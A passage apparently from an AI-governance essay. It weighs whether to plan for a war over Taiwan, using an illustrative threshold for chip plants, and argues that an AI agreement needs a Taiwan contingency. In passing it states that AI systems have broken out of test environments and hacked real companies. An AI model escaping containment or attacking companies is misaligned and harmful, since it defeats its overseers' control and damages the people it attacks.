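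The values are invented, so the thresholds are only illustrative. The example also assumes that none of the policies affects the chance of war. Suppose instead that p is 22 per cent, that a war would subtract 100 points, and that building the chip plants makes war more likely by giving Beijing a limited time in which to act. The plants would then do more harm than good if they raised the chance of war by more than about 3.8 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the real increase would exceed that, which is a good reason to build the plants in ways that are less likely to alarm Beijing.

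### Does planning for war waste effort?

Few people work on AI governance, and they already face serious problems. AI systems have broken out of test environments and hacked real companies, and the shortest forecasts have AI taking over most AI research within a year or two. Studying what might happen to export controls in a blockade would take time away from those problems. Sosis accepts part of this argument for readers who are confident that AI timelines are short.

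The objection is mostly right for people who hold that view. In the example above, the agreement is still the better choice even if war is unlikely to come first. But a specialist in testing AI models who expects AGI in 2028 would be wrong to spend the time before then studying landing barges.

Most of the work of preparing for a war falls to defence ministries, energy companies and chipmakers, which can build fuel tanks and chip-packaging plants without taking anyone away from AI safety. People working on AI governance have much less to do, mainly checking whether each governance plan would still work during a blockade and finding out who would negotiate about chips if one began. A few people could do a useful amount of this in several months.

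The objection also depends on short timelines, and forecasters disagree about those. On the expert panel's dates, a war before AGI is a real possibility, and a ten-year agreement that ignores Taiwan has a serious gap. Even on short timelines, Plan A would need to begin in 2028 or 2029, which overlaps with the period of danger over Taiwan. Its designers have put a great deal of effort into how to catch a country that hides 1.5 per cent of its chips. It would be reasonable to put a fraction of that effort into what happens to the deal if the PLA surrounds Taiwan, where most of the chips come from.
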